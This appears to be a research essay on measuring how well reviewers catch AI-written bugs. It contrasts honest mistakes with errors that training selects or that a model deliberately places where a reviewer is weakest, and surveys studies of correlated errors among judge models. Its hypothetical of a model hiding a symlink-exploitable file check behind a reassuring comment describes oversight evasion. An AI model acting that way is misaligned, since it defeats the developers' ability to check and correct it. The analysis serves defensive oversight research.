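# Honest mistakes versus errors selected to evade an overseer

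## What does an overseer's catch rate measure, and where do a model's errors come from?

Companies that build or use AI models check the models' work before relying on it. A person, a test or a second model checks the output, and the developer accepts or rejects it based on the result. To measure how good a check is, developers usually count how many known faults it finds. For example, a reviewer might read every code change a language model writes before it goes into use. To test the reviewer, the developer provides 100 pieces of code with one known bug in each, and the reviewer catches 92. The developer wants to know what this implies about the next bug the model writes, which nobody has found yet.

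The question already matters in practice for software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of the companies' new code. It also reports more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects. Models now do some of the reviewing too. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained for code review and runs on every proposed change inside the company, because code-writing systems may introduce severe bugs "whether accidentally or intentionally".

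An *overseer* is the person, test, other model, or combination of these that judges a model's output. *Ground truth* is the correct verdict on an output, known independently of the overseer under test. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer marks as wrong, here 92%, and the *miss rate* is the remaining 8%. Medical researchers call the catch rate sensitivity, and machine-learning researchers call it recall. A *false alarm* occurs when the overseer marks a correct output as wrong. The developer's 100 pieces of code are all wrong, so the test can't measure false alarms, and a reviewer who rejected 92% of all code at random would score about the same.

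In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model to critique code. They asked raters separately whether a critique caught a bug specified in advance and whether it reported bugs that did not exist. Missed bugs and false alarms trade off against each other. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat lower catch rate to get fewer false alarms, since engineers bypass a reviewer that raises too many, and they could shift the same model's balance between the two by changing its instructions. A catch rate therefore describes a reviewer with particular instructions, tools and time, and it may not hold if a developer changes any of these.

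Ground truth is harder to get than the example suggests. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), assumes that each output has a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately, as when a judge cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. But somebody has to find a naturally occurring bug before it can serve as a test item, so a list of known bugs over-represents those that are easy to find. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their test set contains only issues people had already identified, and McAleese and colleagues note that such bugs are typically easier for people to spot.

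### One reviewer, several catch rates

If an overseer catches 92 of 100 bugs, and the trials are independent, the usual 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is about 85% to 96%. Testing more bugs from the same source would narrow that interval, but it would not make the sample representative of bugs from other sources.

The reason is visible once the rate is broken into parts. Call the probability that a given overseer catches a given error the error's *detectability*. If a population contains n kinds of error, with shares p₁ to pₙ and detectabilities d₁ to dₙ, the catch rate is the average of the detectabilities, weighted by the shares:

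C = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

Suppose the reviewer catches 99% of crashes on ordinary input and 64% of subtle security faults. If 80 of the developer's 100 bugs are crashes and 20 are security faults, the overall catch rate is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 92%. If 20 are crashes and 80 are security faults, the rate drops to 71%, even though the reviewer is just as good at catching each kind of bug.

Doctors know this as the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace it to patients near a test's cut-off, whom a small measurement error is most likely to misclassify. A pregnancy test would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either definitely pregnant or very likely not, than in the wider community, which includes women in the earliest stages. They advise evaluating a test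 on the population in which doctors will use it.

The effect can be large, even when no one is trying to hide anything. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) had the same pathologists look for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in tissue from patients in Portugal and Mozambique, with a DNA test as ground truth. The pathologists found the bacterium in 100 of 104 infected Portuguese patients (96.2%) and in 63 of 95 infected Mozambicans (66.3%). Lunet and colleagues think the rate was lower in Mozambique probably because patients there carried fewer bacteria. The DNA testing differed somewhat between the countries, but they argue that any infections it missed in Mozambique would make the pathologists' true detection rate there even lower.

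Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer consistently found a higher share of known issues in code written by people than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding system. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024), an older study of a model also named Codex, found that the model's bugs generally differed from those of human programmers and that its faulty code could look correct at first glance. If the developer's 100 bugs came from human programmers, the 92% catch rate may not hold even for the model's honest mistakes.

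### Honest mistakes, selected errors and placed errors

The source of a model's errors affects which ones a reviewer encounters and how often. One task can illustrate every case. McAleese and colleagues show a request for a Python function that opens a file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the path started with "/safedir". This check looks sensible and works on ordinary input, but it also accepts a path in a neighbouring directory called, say, "/safedir-old", and a user can get around it with a symbolic link, a file that points to another location.

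An *honest mistake* is an error made while trying to do the task well, with no pressure or wish to get it past the overseer. The model writes the faulty test because similar code is common in the material it learned from, or because it overlooks symbolic links. The reviewer's habits do not contribute to the bug. The reviewer may still miss it for the same reason the model made it, so honest mistakes are not necessarily easy to catch.

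Training can make a model's errors depend on the reviewer's habits. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces several answers to the same request, and people rate or rank them. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model over many rounds so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The adjustment therefore favours answers that raters approve, and correctness matters only as far as they can recognise it. McAleese and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of the method. Averaging many ratings would cancel out random errors, but UK AISI points to causes of error such as limited attention and cognitive bias, which can push many raters in the same direction.

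A *selected error* is one that survives training or filtering because the overseer misses it. The model need not intend this. Suppose raters try the file function on a few ordinary paths but never on a symbolic link. They mark down answers that crash but rate an answer with the faulty directory test as highly as a sound one. Training then discourages the crashes but not the faulty test. How strongly real training has this effect is an empirical question, but filtering alone can produce it. When the reviewer has removed 92 of 100 honest mistakes, the eight left in the accepted code are the ones this reviewer missed. If the reviewer always gives the same code the same verdict, a second reading would catch none of them.

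A *placed error* is an error deliberately put where its maker expects the check to fail. Here the faulty function serves some aim of the model's, such as leaving itself a way to read files outside the directory. The model predicts that the reviewer will try ordinary paths and won't think of symbolic links, so it writes a directory test that symbolic links can get past. It might add a comment arguing that the test is safe. The error is placed if a prediction about the reviewer helps determine which error appears, even if the model is neither malicious nor conscious.

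The faulty line of code can be identical in all of these cases. If everything else the reviewer sees is also identical, the error has the same detectability in each case, and even a skilled reviewer can't tell its origin from the code. Origin affects the shares in the formula above. The rates of honest mistakes depend on the model's weaknesses. Selection removes the errors that the overseer notices and leaves the rest, and a model that places errors deliberately can concentrate them where it expects detectability to be lowest. The misleading comment also changes what the reviewer reads, which may lower the detectability of the line itself.

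*Inserted errors* are errors that experimenters add to an output to test a reviewer, so that the right verdict is known from the start. An experimenter could put the faulty directory test into a sound version of the file function and see whether the reviewer objects. McAleese and colleagues used inserted errors because many natural answers contain no severe bug, and because raters may fail to notice an important fault that a critique has missed. They kept separate test sets for "Human Detected Bugs", which a rater had already found in a model's answer, and "Human Inserted Bugs", which contractors had written into model answers with instructions to be subtle.

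The kind of error an inserted bug resembles depends on how the experimenter chooses it. Bugs copied from a model's record, in proportion to how often the model makes them, would stand in for honest mistakes. Bugs kept because an earlier reviewer missed them would resemble selected errors. A contractor who studies the reviewer and then hides a bug imitates a placed error, but only as well as the contractor's ingenuity allows. Interpreting a developer's catch rate on inserted errors therefore requires knowing what instructions were given to the people who inserted them.

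### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Research on how to keep checking models as they improve is called scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues trace the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, who described the problem as making good use of limited human supervision in training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focus instead on how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The code reviewer may fail because there is too much code to read or because they don't understand it. Many proposed remedies give the overseer help, such as a second model that criticises the first one's answer, or two models that argue opposite sides in front of a judge, which is called debate.

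Such methods are hard to test, because where no human can judge an output, no human can say whether the overseer judged it correctly. Cotra (2021) proposed a way round this, called *sandwiching*, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, and ask whether the less capable group can be helped to match the judgement of the more capable one. In her coding example, developers first train a model on demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers, then try to match the result with a process that people who cannot code could carry out. Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into an experimental design. The non-experts work with the model, without help from the experts, until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then grade the outcome, and the researchers revise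 the method and repeat the cycle. Because the experts supply the ground truth, the researchers can count the non-experts' misses. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to users with little software expertise who direct a model in drafting requirements for a program.

Most sandwiching experiments use a model that is not trying to deceive anyone, partly because the available models are assistants trained to help. Bowman and colleagues used one trained purely for helpfulness, and said explicitly that future models might mislead people on purpose. A model with ordinary gaps in its knowledge also suits these experiments, because they test whether people who know less than a model can get reliable work from it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose such a model to see how people judge its real answers when they know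 it is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

Related experiments make a model argue for falsehoods. In consultancy, the experimenter assigns the model the right answer half the time and a wrong answer otherwise, and the model has to persuade a judge either way. Debate also puts a model on the wrong side of a question, and Bowman and colleagues value it for producing capable misleading behaviour even in a normally helpful model. These designs make the overseer's task harder, but the experimenter still chooses which questions the model argues falsely about, and the model chooses only its arguments. A model that selected its errors to evade the overseer would also choose the questions, and might answer honestly wherever it predicted the judge would do well.

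A developer who has measured a reviewer's catch rate on a test needs to know whether it will hold for the code the reviewer sees afterwards. Let p₁ to pₙ be the shares of each kind of error in the test, q₁ to qₙ the shares in the later code, and d₁ to dₙ the reviewer's chances of catching each kind. If the reviewer stays the same, the catch rate changes by (q₁ − p₁)d₁ + … + (qₙ − pₙ)dₙ. This sum is zero if every error is equally detectable, which is rarely true of bugs, or if the shifts between easier and harder errors cancel out. A random sample of the model's honest mistakes on the same kind of task would meet the second condition, apart from chance, as long as the later errors are also honest mistakes. Selected and placed errors carry no such guarantee, because the overseer's weak spots help determine which errors reach it or remain.

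## How far can the catch rate fall when errors are chosen instead of arising by chance?

The more freely something can choose among errors, the less the honest catch rate limits the result. The weighted average of detectabilities makes this exact. For honest mistakes it is

C = Σ P(e)d(e)

where Σ adds up the terms for all errors e, P(e) is an error's share of the honest mistakes and d(e) is its detectability. An error here means the whole faulty output, including any comment that comes with it. A *chooser* replaces the shares P(e) with other shares Q(e), and the catch rate becomes Σ Q(e)d(e). The chooser may be a model that places errors, or a training process or filter that selects them.

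The catch rate is an average of the detectabilities of the errors that occur, so it can't fall below the lowest detectability among the available errors. A chooser that knows how detectable each error is and can produce any of them reaches that minimum by always producing the least detectable one. How often each error occurs among honest mistakes doesn't affect the minimum. A reviewer who catches 99.9% of honest mistakes may miss one kind of error every time, as long as that kind makes up no more than 0.1% of those mistakes. Only a check with a guarantee for every possible error would rule this out.

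### Choosing among five kinds of bug

Suppose the developer could sort the model's honest mistakes into five kinds and knew how often the reviewer catches each kind. The faulty directory test belongs to the last kind.

| Kind of bug | Share of honest mistakes | Detectability | Share if the least detectable of 10 goes in | Share if the least detectable of 100 goes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on ordinary input | 50% | 0.99 | 0.1% | 0% |
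| Wrong result on ordinary input | 30% | 0.95 | 10.6% | 0% |
| Wrong result on unusual input | 15% | 0.80 | 49.1% | 0.6% |
| Security fault visible in the code | 4% | 0.50 | 30.6% | 36.0% |
| Security fault that depends on the system around the code | 1% | 0.05 | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| **Catch rate** | **92%** | | **65%** | **22%** |

Bugs on ordinary input account for 78 of the 92 percentage points in the honest catch rate. The last kind accounts for only 0.05 points, so the reviewer's near-total failure on it barely affects the total. The developer's test of 100 bugs would have a 37% chance of including no bugs of that kind. A perfectly informed chooser would submit only bugs of that kind, and the reviewer would catch 5% of them.

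The last two columns describe a more limited chooser, which makes n honest mistakes at random and submits the one the reviewer is least likely to catch. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probabilities for procedures of this form, in which a developer samples n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. With ten draws, the chance that none is of the last kind is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the chooser has such a bug to submit 9.6% of the time. The chance that the ten include no security fault of either kind is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%. The difference, 30.6% when calculated from the unrounded figures, is how often a visible security fault is the best the chooser can find. The other shares are calculated in the same way. With 1,000 draws, the catch rate is within 0.01 percentage points of 5%.

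A developer might, for instance, generate ten candidate programs and keep the one that a reviewing model rates highest. If all ten contain a bug, this tends to select the bug that the reviewer is worst at detecting. The effect is weaker when some of the ten are correct, because the reviewer may well rate one of those highest.

### How quickly the rate falls

Training usually shifts a model's habits by degrees. In the standard formal description, which Beirami and colleagues set out, the developer maximises the model's average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by an exponential function of its reward. Suppose an error earns a reward of 1 if the reviewer misses it and 0 if the reviewer catches it. Its expected reward is then 1 − d(e), and for any one request the shares of the errors become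 proportional to

P(e) exp(−βd(e))

Here β measures the pressure to get past the reviewer, and it grows as the developer weakens the penalty. At β = 0, the shares are the same as for honest mistakes. No other change in the shares lowers the catch rate further for the same amount of drift, as measured by the penalty.

To see how fast the rate C(β) falls, write Z(β) for the sum of these weights. The catch rate equals −Z′(β)/Z(β), and differentiating once more gives

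dC/dβ = −Var(d)

At each level of pressure β, the catch rate falls at a rate equal to the variance in detectability among the errors the model makes at that level. In the example, the variance starts at 0.0195, so the first small increases in β lower the catch rate by about 2 percentage points per unit. The catch rate is still 90% at β = 1. By β = 5 it is 51% and falling about eight times as fast as at the start, because the variance has grown to 0.16. At β = 10 the reviewer catches 8% of errors. The decline starts slowly because nearly all the errors are easy to catch, and it slows again once nearly all of them are hard to catch. A developer who saw only a small drop early in training couldn't safely extrapolate from it. Real training may follow this curve loosely or hardly at all, and only experiments can settle which.

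A limit on how far the shares can move also limits the damage. Suppose no error is more than w times as common among the chosen errors as among honest mistakes, so that Q(e) ≤ wP(e). Multiplying each side by the chance of a miss, 1 − d(e), and adding up gives

Σ Q(e)(1 − d(e)) ≤ w Σ P(e)(1 − d(e))

The miss rate is therefore at most w times the honest miss rate. The reviewer in the example misses 8% of honest mistakes, so doubling the frequency of some errors can raise the miss rate to at most 16%.

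Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same reasoning for the quantilizer, a proposed software agent that ranks the actions a person might ordinarily take and picks one at random from the top fraction instead of always taking the highest-ranked. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an agent that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost of at most ten times that of the ordinary actions. This follows from a result that Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, that picking from the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is.

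The bound is simple but loose. In the example, it allows a miss rate above 100% once w passes about 12.6. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives the exact worst case for a prediction model on any group that makes up at least a share α of the population. It is the model's average loss over the share α on which it does worst. For the reviewer, α is 1/w. With w = 10, the last kind of bug can rise from 1% to 10% of the total and visible security faults from 4% to 40%, while wrong results on unusual input make up the other half. The reviewer then catches 60.5%, compared with 85% for w = 2, 41% for w = 20 and 5% for w = 100.

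These figures also apply to a chooser that submits the least detectable of n draws, because it can only submit an error it has drawn, so no error becomes more than n times as common. For ten draws the worst case is therefore 60.5%, a little below the 65% in the table. Li and colleagues also work backwards from an acceptable loss to find how small a group can be before its loss exceeds that level. If the developer needed a catch rate of at least 80%, the reviewer would meet that requirement only while no kind of bug became more than about three times as common as in honest work.

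Testing on honest mistakes does not measure w, so the developer needs another reason to believe a particular value. The guarantee also disappears for errors that never occur by accident. Carey shows that if an agent can take even one action outside the ordinary range, its performance has no lower limit. A bug with a comment written to mislead this particular reviewer may be such an action, with P(e) equal to zero, so that no finite w covers it. The factor also compounds when a harm requires several errors to get through together. If w = 10 for each of three independent errors, all three could get through up to 1,000 times as often as by chance. MIRI reports that Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

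Sorting errors into broad kinds can also hide variation within each kind. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors varied far more between patient groups defined by both age and race than age or race alone suggested. The 0.05 in the table is an average over many bugs, so a chooser able to tell those bugs apart could pick ones that are caught even less often.

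These difficulties remain even if the reviewer catches every honest mistake in a test. If the reviewer's true miss rate on honest mistakes were m, the chance of catching all of n independent ones would be (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once m exceeds about 3/n. Catching all of 300 honest mistakes would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the honest miss rate is below 1%. If some errors might become up to w times as common when they are chosen, the same test shows only that the miss rate on chosen errors is below about 3w/n. With w = 100, the reviewer would have to catch all of about 6,000 honest mistakes to show a miss rate under 5%. A kind of bug that made up 0.1% of honest mistakes would be missing from 74% of tests with 300 bugs.

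### When choosing makes a difference

None of this means that choice always lowers the catch rate. Let r(e) = Q(e)/P(e) be the factor by which an error becomes more or less common. As long as every chosen error also occurs among honest mistakes, the change in the catch rate is exactly the covariance of r and d over those mistakes, which splits into a product:

change in catch rate = ρ × σᵣ × σ_d

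Here σ_d is the standard deviation of detectability, σᵣ is the standard deviation of the factors r(e), and ρ is the correlation between the two. For the chooser with ten draws, they are about 0.14, 2.0 and −0.97, which gives the drop of 27 points from 92% to 65%. If any of these is zero, the catch rate does not change. The catch rate therefore falls only if errors differ in detectability, the chooser can predict the difference, and the chooser has more than one error to choose from.

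Catch rates can differ widely between kinds of error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on 145 verified errors in scientific manuscripts. The better one caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims and errors in p-values, but neither caught any case where the text reversed the direction of a trend. The 145 errors were spread over several kinds, so a count of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, but it suggests a much lower rate than for the statistical errors.

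Someone who knows how a check works can sometimes predict which errors it will miss. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) introduces a test set of 2,526 bibliography entries, with 14 kinds of false citation. One checker, which only looks up whether an entry's DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication) exists, caught 22% of the false entries. It will miss a real DOI attached to the wrong title. The ranking of checkers also depended on which kinds of inaccuracy counted as false citations, so which checker is better can change with the mix of errors.

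A less mechanical reviewer is harder to predict, partly because what it catches depends on instructions that whoever chooses the errors may not know. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers asked language models to find faults in chains of reasoning. The models caught 31% of omitted steps with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the kinds of error to look for. They wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains in both cases. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, they caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains. A model that hid its errors in omissions because it expected the generic prompt would have been caught far more often than it expected if the reviewer had received either of the other prompts.

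A chooser gains less if it is poor at predicting which bugs the reviewer will miss. If the chooser with ten draws ranked the bugs correctly half the time and otherwise picked one at random, the reviewer would catch 79% of its submissions instead of 65%. A chooser with mistaken beliefs about the reviewer could make ρ positive and raise the catch rate above 92%.

Adding a second reviewer also makes it harder to predict which errors will be missed, if the two reviewers have different weak spots. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a different model caught 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. The combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the gain may come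 more from using a more capable reviewer than from using a different one. Song also couldn't verify many of the records of the original model's reviews, and the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

Repeated access to a reviewer can make up for a poor understanding of how to fool it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of the games. KataGo's record against ordinary players had not revealed this weakness. Go is a special case, since the opponent could practise against the program and a win is easy to recognise. According to the essay, a final check that a model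 meets only once would probably be much harder to fool, because the model may know little about the check and can't learn by trial and error, but training provides that trial and error when it selects for errors that evade an overseer.

The last requirement is that more than one error would serve the model's purpose. A crash wouldn't help a model trying to access files outside a directory, but if both kinds of security fault would, it can choose the one that the reviewer catches 5% of the time. A model trying to falsify the results of a calculation may have to use one of the two kinds of wrong result, and the reviewer catches each of those at least 80% of the time. If only one error would work, the catch rate is that error's detectability. When training selects the errors, the catch rate depends in the same way on the variety of answers that the model tries during training.

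### Why a harmful error may be easier to catch

A model free to choose any error can pick the one with the lowest d(e), which is no higher than the average. But a placed error has to serve the model's aim, and its effect may give it away. If the aim required crashes on ordinary input, the reviewer would catch 99% of the placed errors, compared with 92% of honest mistakes. Whether placed errors are caught less often than honest mistakes therefore depends on how easy the useful errors are to catch in a particular task.

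The catch rate also depends on how much the model loses when it is caught. Suppose a missed bug of the last kind is worth 1 unit to the model, a missed security fault of the visible kind 5, and any other missed bug 20. With no penalty for being caught, the model's best choice is a wrong result on unusual input, which the reviewer catches 80% of the time. Its expected gain is 20 × 0.20, or 4. If the model instead loses 5 units per catch, the expected gain from a wrong result on unusual input falls to zero. The last kind still yields 0.95 − 0.25, or 0.70, and becomes the best choice. The penalty therefore lowers the catch rate from 80% to 5%. If the expected damage equals the model's gain from missed bugs, it also falls, from 4 units per attempt to 0.95, so a lower catch rate may mean less danger when the errors chosen achieve little.

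Many aims also require more than one error. If the reviewer's chances of catching each are independent, k errors with detectability d all get through with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. Twenty bugs of the last kind, each with a 5% chance of being caught, would all go unseen 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and at least one catch becomes more likely than not by the fourteenth bug. A model that must keep deceiving the reviewer is therefore much more likely to be caught than the 5% suggests.

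Independence is a strong assumption here. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the reviewer knows how symbolic links work, and that a reviewer who knows catches every such bug while one who doesn't catches none. Each bug still has a 5% chance of being caught, but now all twenty go unseen 95% of the time. How much repetition helps therefore depends on whether the reviewer misses errors through momentary inattention or through ignorance. In *Critical or Compliant?*, the checkers' verdicts on omissions varied when the researchers repeated the same request. That is closer to inattention, so a second reading would catch some of what the first one missed.

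Repetition can also help the model. If the developer only fixes the bugs the reviewer finds and lets the model continue, one success may be all the model needs. Even at a detectability of 92%, at least one of 20 independent bugs gets through 81% of the time. The developer may have no reason to respond more strongly, because a placed bug can look exactly like an honest mistake. A record of the kinds of bug the reviewer finds could provide such a reason. In the example, the reviewer would catch a bug of the last kind about once in every 2,000 honest mistakes, whereas a model that placed 20 bugs of that kind would be caught once on average.

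## Are a cooperative model's mistakes unrelated to what its overseer can check?

A model's honest mistakes can be concentrated in the reviewer's weak spots, even though the reviewer has no influence on them. This happens when the same tasks are difficult for both the model and the reviewer. A developer who inserts errors evenly across the model's work then can't expect the reviewer to catch the model's own mistakes at the same rate.

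Suppose a model completes 1,000 programming tasks, 800 easy and 200 hard. To test the reviewer, the developer also inserts one error into a correct solution to each task.

| | 800 easy tasks | 200 hard tasks | All 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is wrong | 2% | 40% | 9.6% |
| Chance that the reviewer catches an error | 95% | 40% | |
| Inserted errors caught | 760 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |
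| Model's own mistakes caught | 15.2 of 16 | 32 of 80 | 47.2 of 96 (49%) |

The reviewer catches 84% of the inserted errors but only 49% of the model's own mistakes, because 80 of the 96 mistakes are in hard tasks. The covariance formula for a model that chooses where to err gives the same drop of 35 percentage points, although this model did not choose. If it deliberately placed all its errors in hard tasks, the catch rate would fall only another 9 points, to 40%. In this case, the developer overestimates the catch rate more by testing on evenly inserted errors instead of the model's own than by ignoring deliberate placement.

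### How often models make the same mistakes

When the overseer is another model, it may check an answer by working out its own and comparing the two. It then misses exactly the errors that it makes itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this could happen. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

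Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues also graded the models against a judge model's answers instead of the correct ones. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because every mistake they shared with it counted as correct.

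Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, let the judges read the answers before giving a verdict. They posed 8,707 questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once for a free-text answer. From the multiple-choice answers they calculated how similar each model was to each of nine judges, using a measure of the form

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

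Chance agreement here means how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, and a pair that agrees only that often scores 0. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Judges accepted more answers from models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller model was right less often (41% against 51% on the multiple-choice version). Accuracy explains part of the overall correlation, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for it.

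A judge's acceptance rate counts both missed errors and correctly accepted answers, so it doesn't show what share of errors the judge catches. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the misses separately, using six openly available models that answer questions about medical images. When each model checked its own answers in a fresh conversation, it accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average and caught the other 29%. All six models then judged the same set of wrong answers without knowing which model had produced each.

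Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, even after Jin and colleagues adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were in general. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, so a judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. When the researchers hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time, so the judges weren't simply deferring to an answer in front of them.

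A model sometimes misses its own error even though it has the knowledge to catch it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the tested models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from outside. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompted the models to correct some of the errors they had missed. This weakness depends on how the developer presents the work, so giving the work to a fresh copy of the model might help, but the shared mistakes that Jin and colleagues found would remain.

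### Panels of judges

If each judge had its own weak spots, a panel would cover most of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The ground truth was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

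9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent.

Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the pairs more finely by difficulty. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and a pair can be hard for models even when people agree on it, so the true share may be larger. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. In their sample of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Shared training data and methods are a plausible cause, but neither study tests them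 directly.

One study of more recent models found much less overlap. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of whether long pieces of work met a list of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by 16% for research tasks and 21% for coding. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as compulsory. These overlaps are hard to compare with Kohli's correlations because they aren't corrected for chance. Two independent judges that were each wrong on 20% of items would share about 11% of their combined errors. Still, the result suggests that correlation between judges varies considerably with the task.

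Correlation between checks matters more as the developer adds them. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives each error its own probability α that a check misses it. The share of errors that get past k checks is the average of αᵏ, which is larger than the kth power of the average α unless every error is equally hard to catch. If 10% of errors are invisible to all the checks, at least 10% will get through however many checks the developer adds. In Han's main example, half of the answers are initially wrong, each check catches 70% of errors, and two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are still wrong, about 20 times what independence would predict. These figures are calculated from an assumed distribution, and a developer would have to estimate the real one. Han argues that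 the estimate requires the model's own errors, since a check can do very well on random errors and still miss the ones this model tends to make.

### Stronger models make subtler mistakes

The worked example assumes that the reviewer catches a smaller share of errors in hard tasks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this by having 15 models judge their own and one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A problem counted as harder if fewer of the models' attempts solved it. The models were more likely to accept correct solutions to easier problems, but the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no consistent trend with difficulty. This counts against the example's assumption, at least for problems with a definite answer.

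The catch rate depended much more on which model had made the error. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 17% of those made by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the models on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't just due to the strong model failing on different problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which revealed the error, while strong models tended to carry an early mistake through a consistent argument. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family, which may account for some of the drop, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

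As a model improves, its mistakes can become harder to catch because it stops making the obvious ones. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) adds that this happens even when the checker shares none of the model's weaknesses. A developer who tested a reviewer on last year's model would probably overestimate how many honest mistakes the same reviewer will catch in this year's model.

### Bugs in code from models and from people

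A developer may also test a reviewer on bugs that people wrote, and studies disagree on how closely these resemble a model's bugs. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that code from the older Codex model shared common mistakes with human code. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* sorted 333 bugs from Codex and two other early models into ten patterns, most of them unusual in human code. For example, the models called functions that did not exist, or wrote an if/else condition with the same statement in both branches.

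In that study's survey, 34 practitioners and researchers rated most of the patterns easy to diagnose, and ordinary programming tools flag some of them automatically. The only pattern they rated quite hard to diagnose was the missing corner case, where the code works on typical input but fails on a case the programmer should have considered. The faulty directory test, which overlooks symbolic links, is one example. Respondents thought missing corner cases and misunderstandings of the request were the patterns most like human mistakes. So with these early models, the strange bugs seemed easier to see than the humanlike ones. However, the ratings are opinions, and the study did not test whether the respondents would have caught the bugs. If newer models make fewer strange mistakes, as Zhou and colleagues' results suggest, a larger share of the remaining mistakes would be hard to see.

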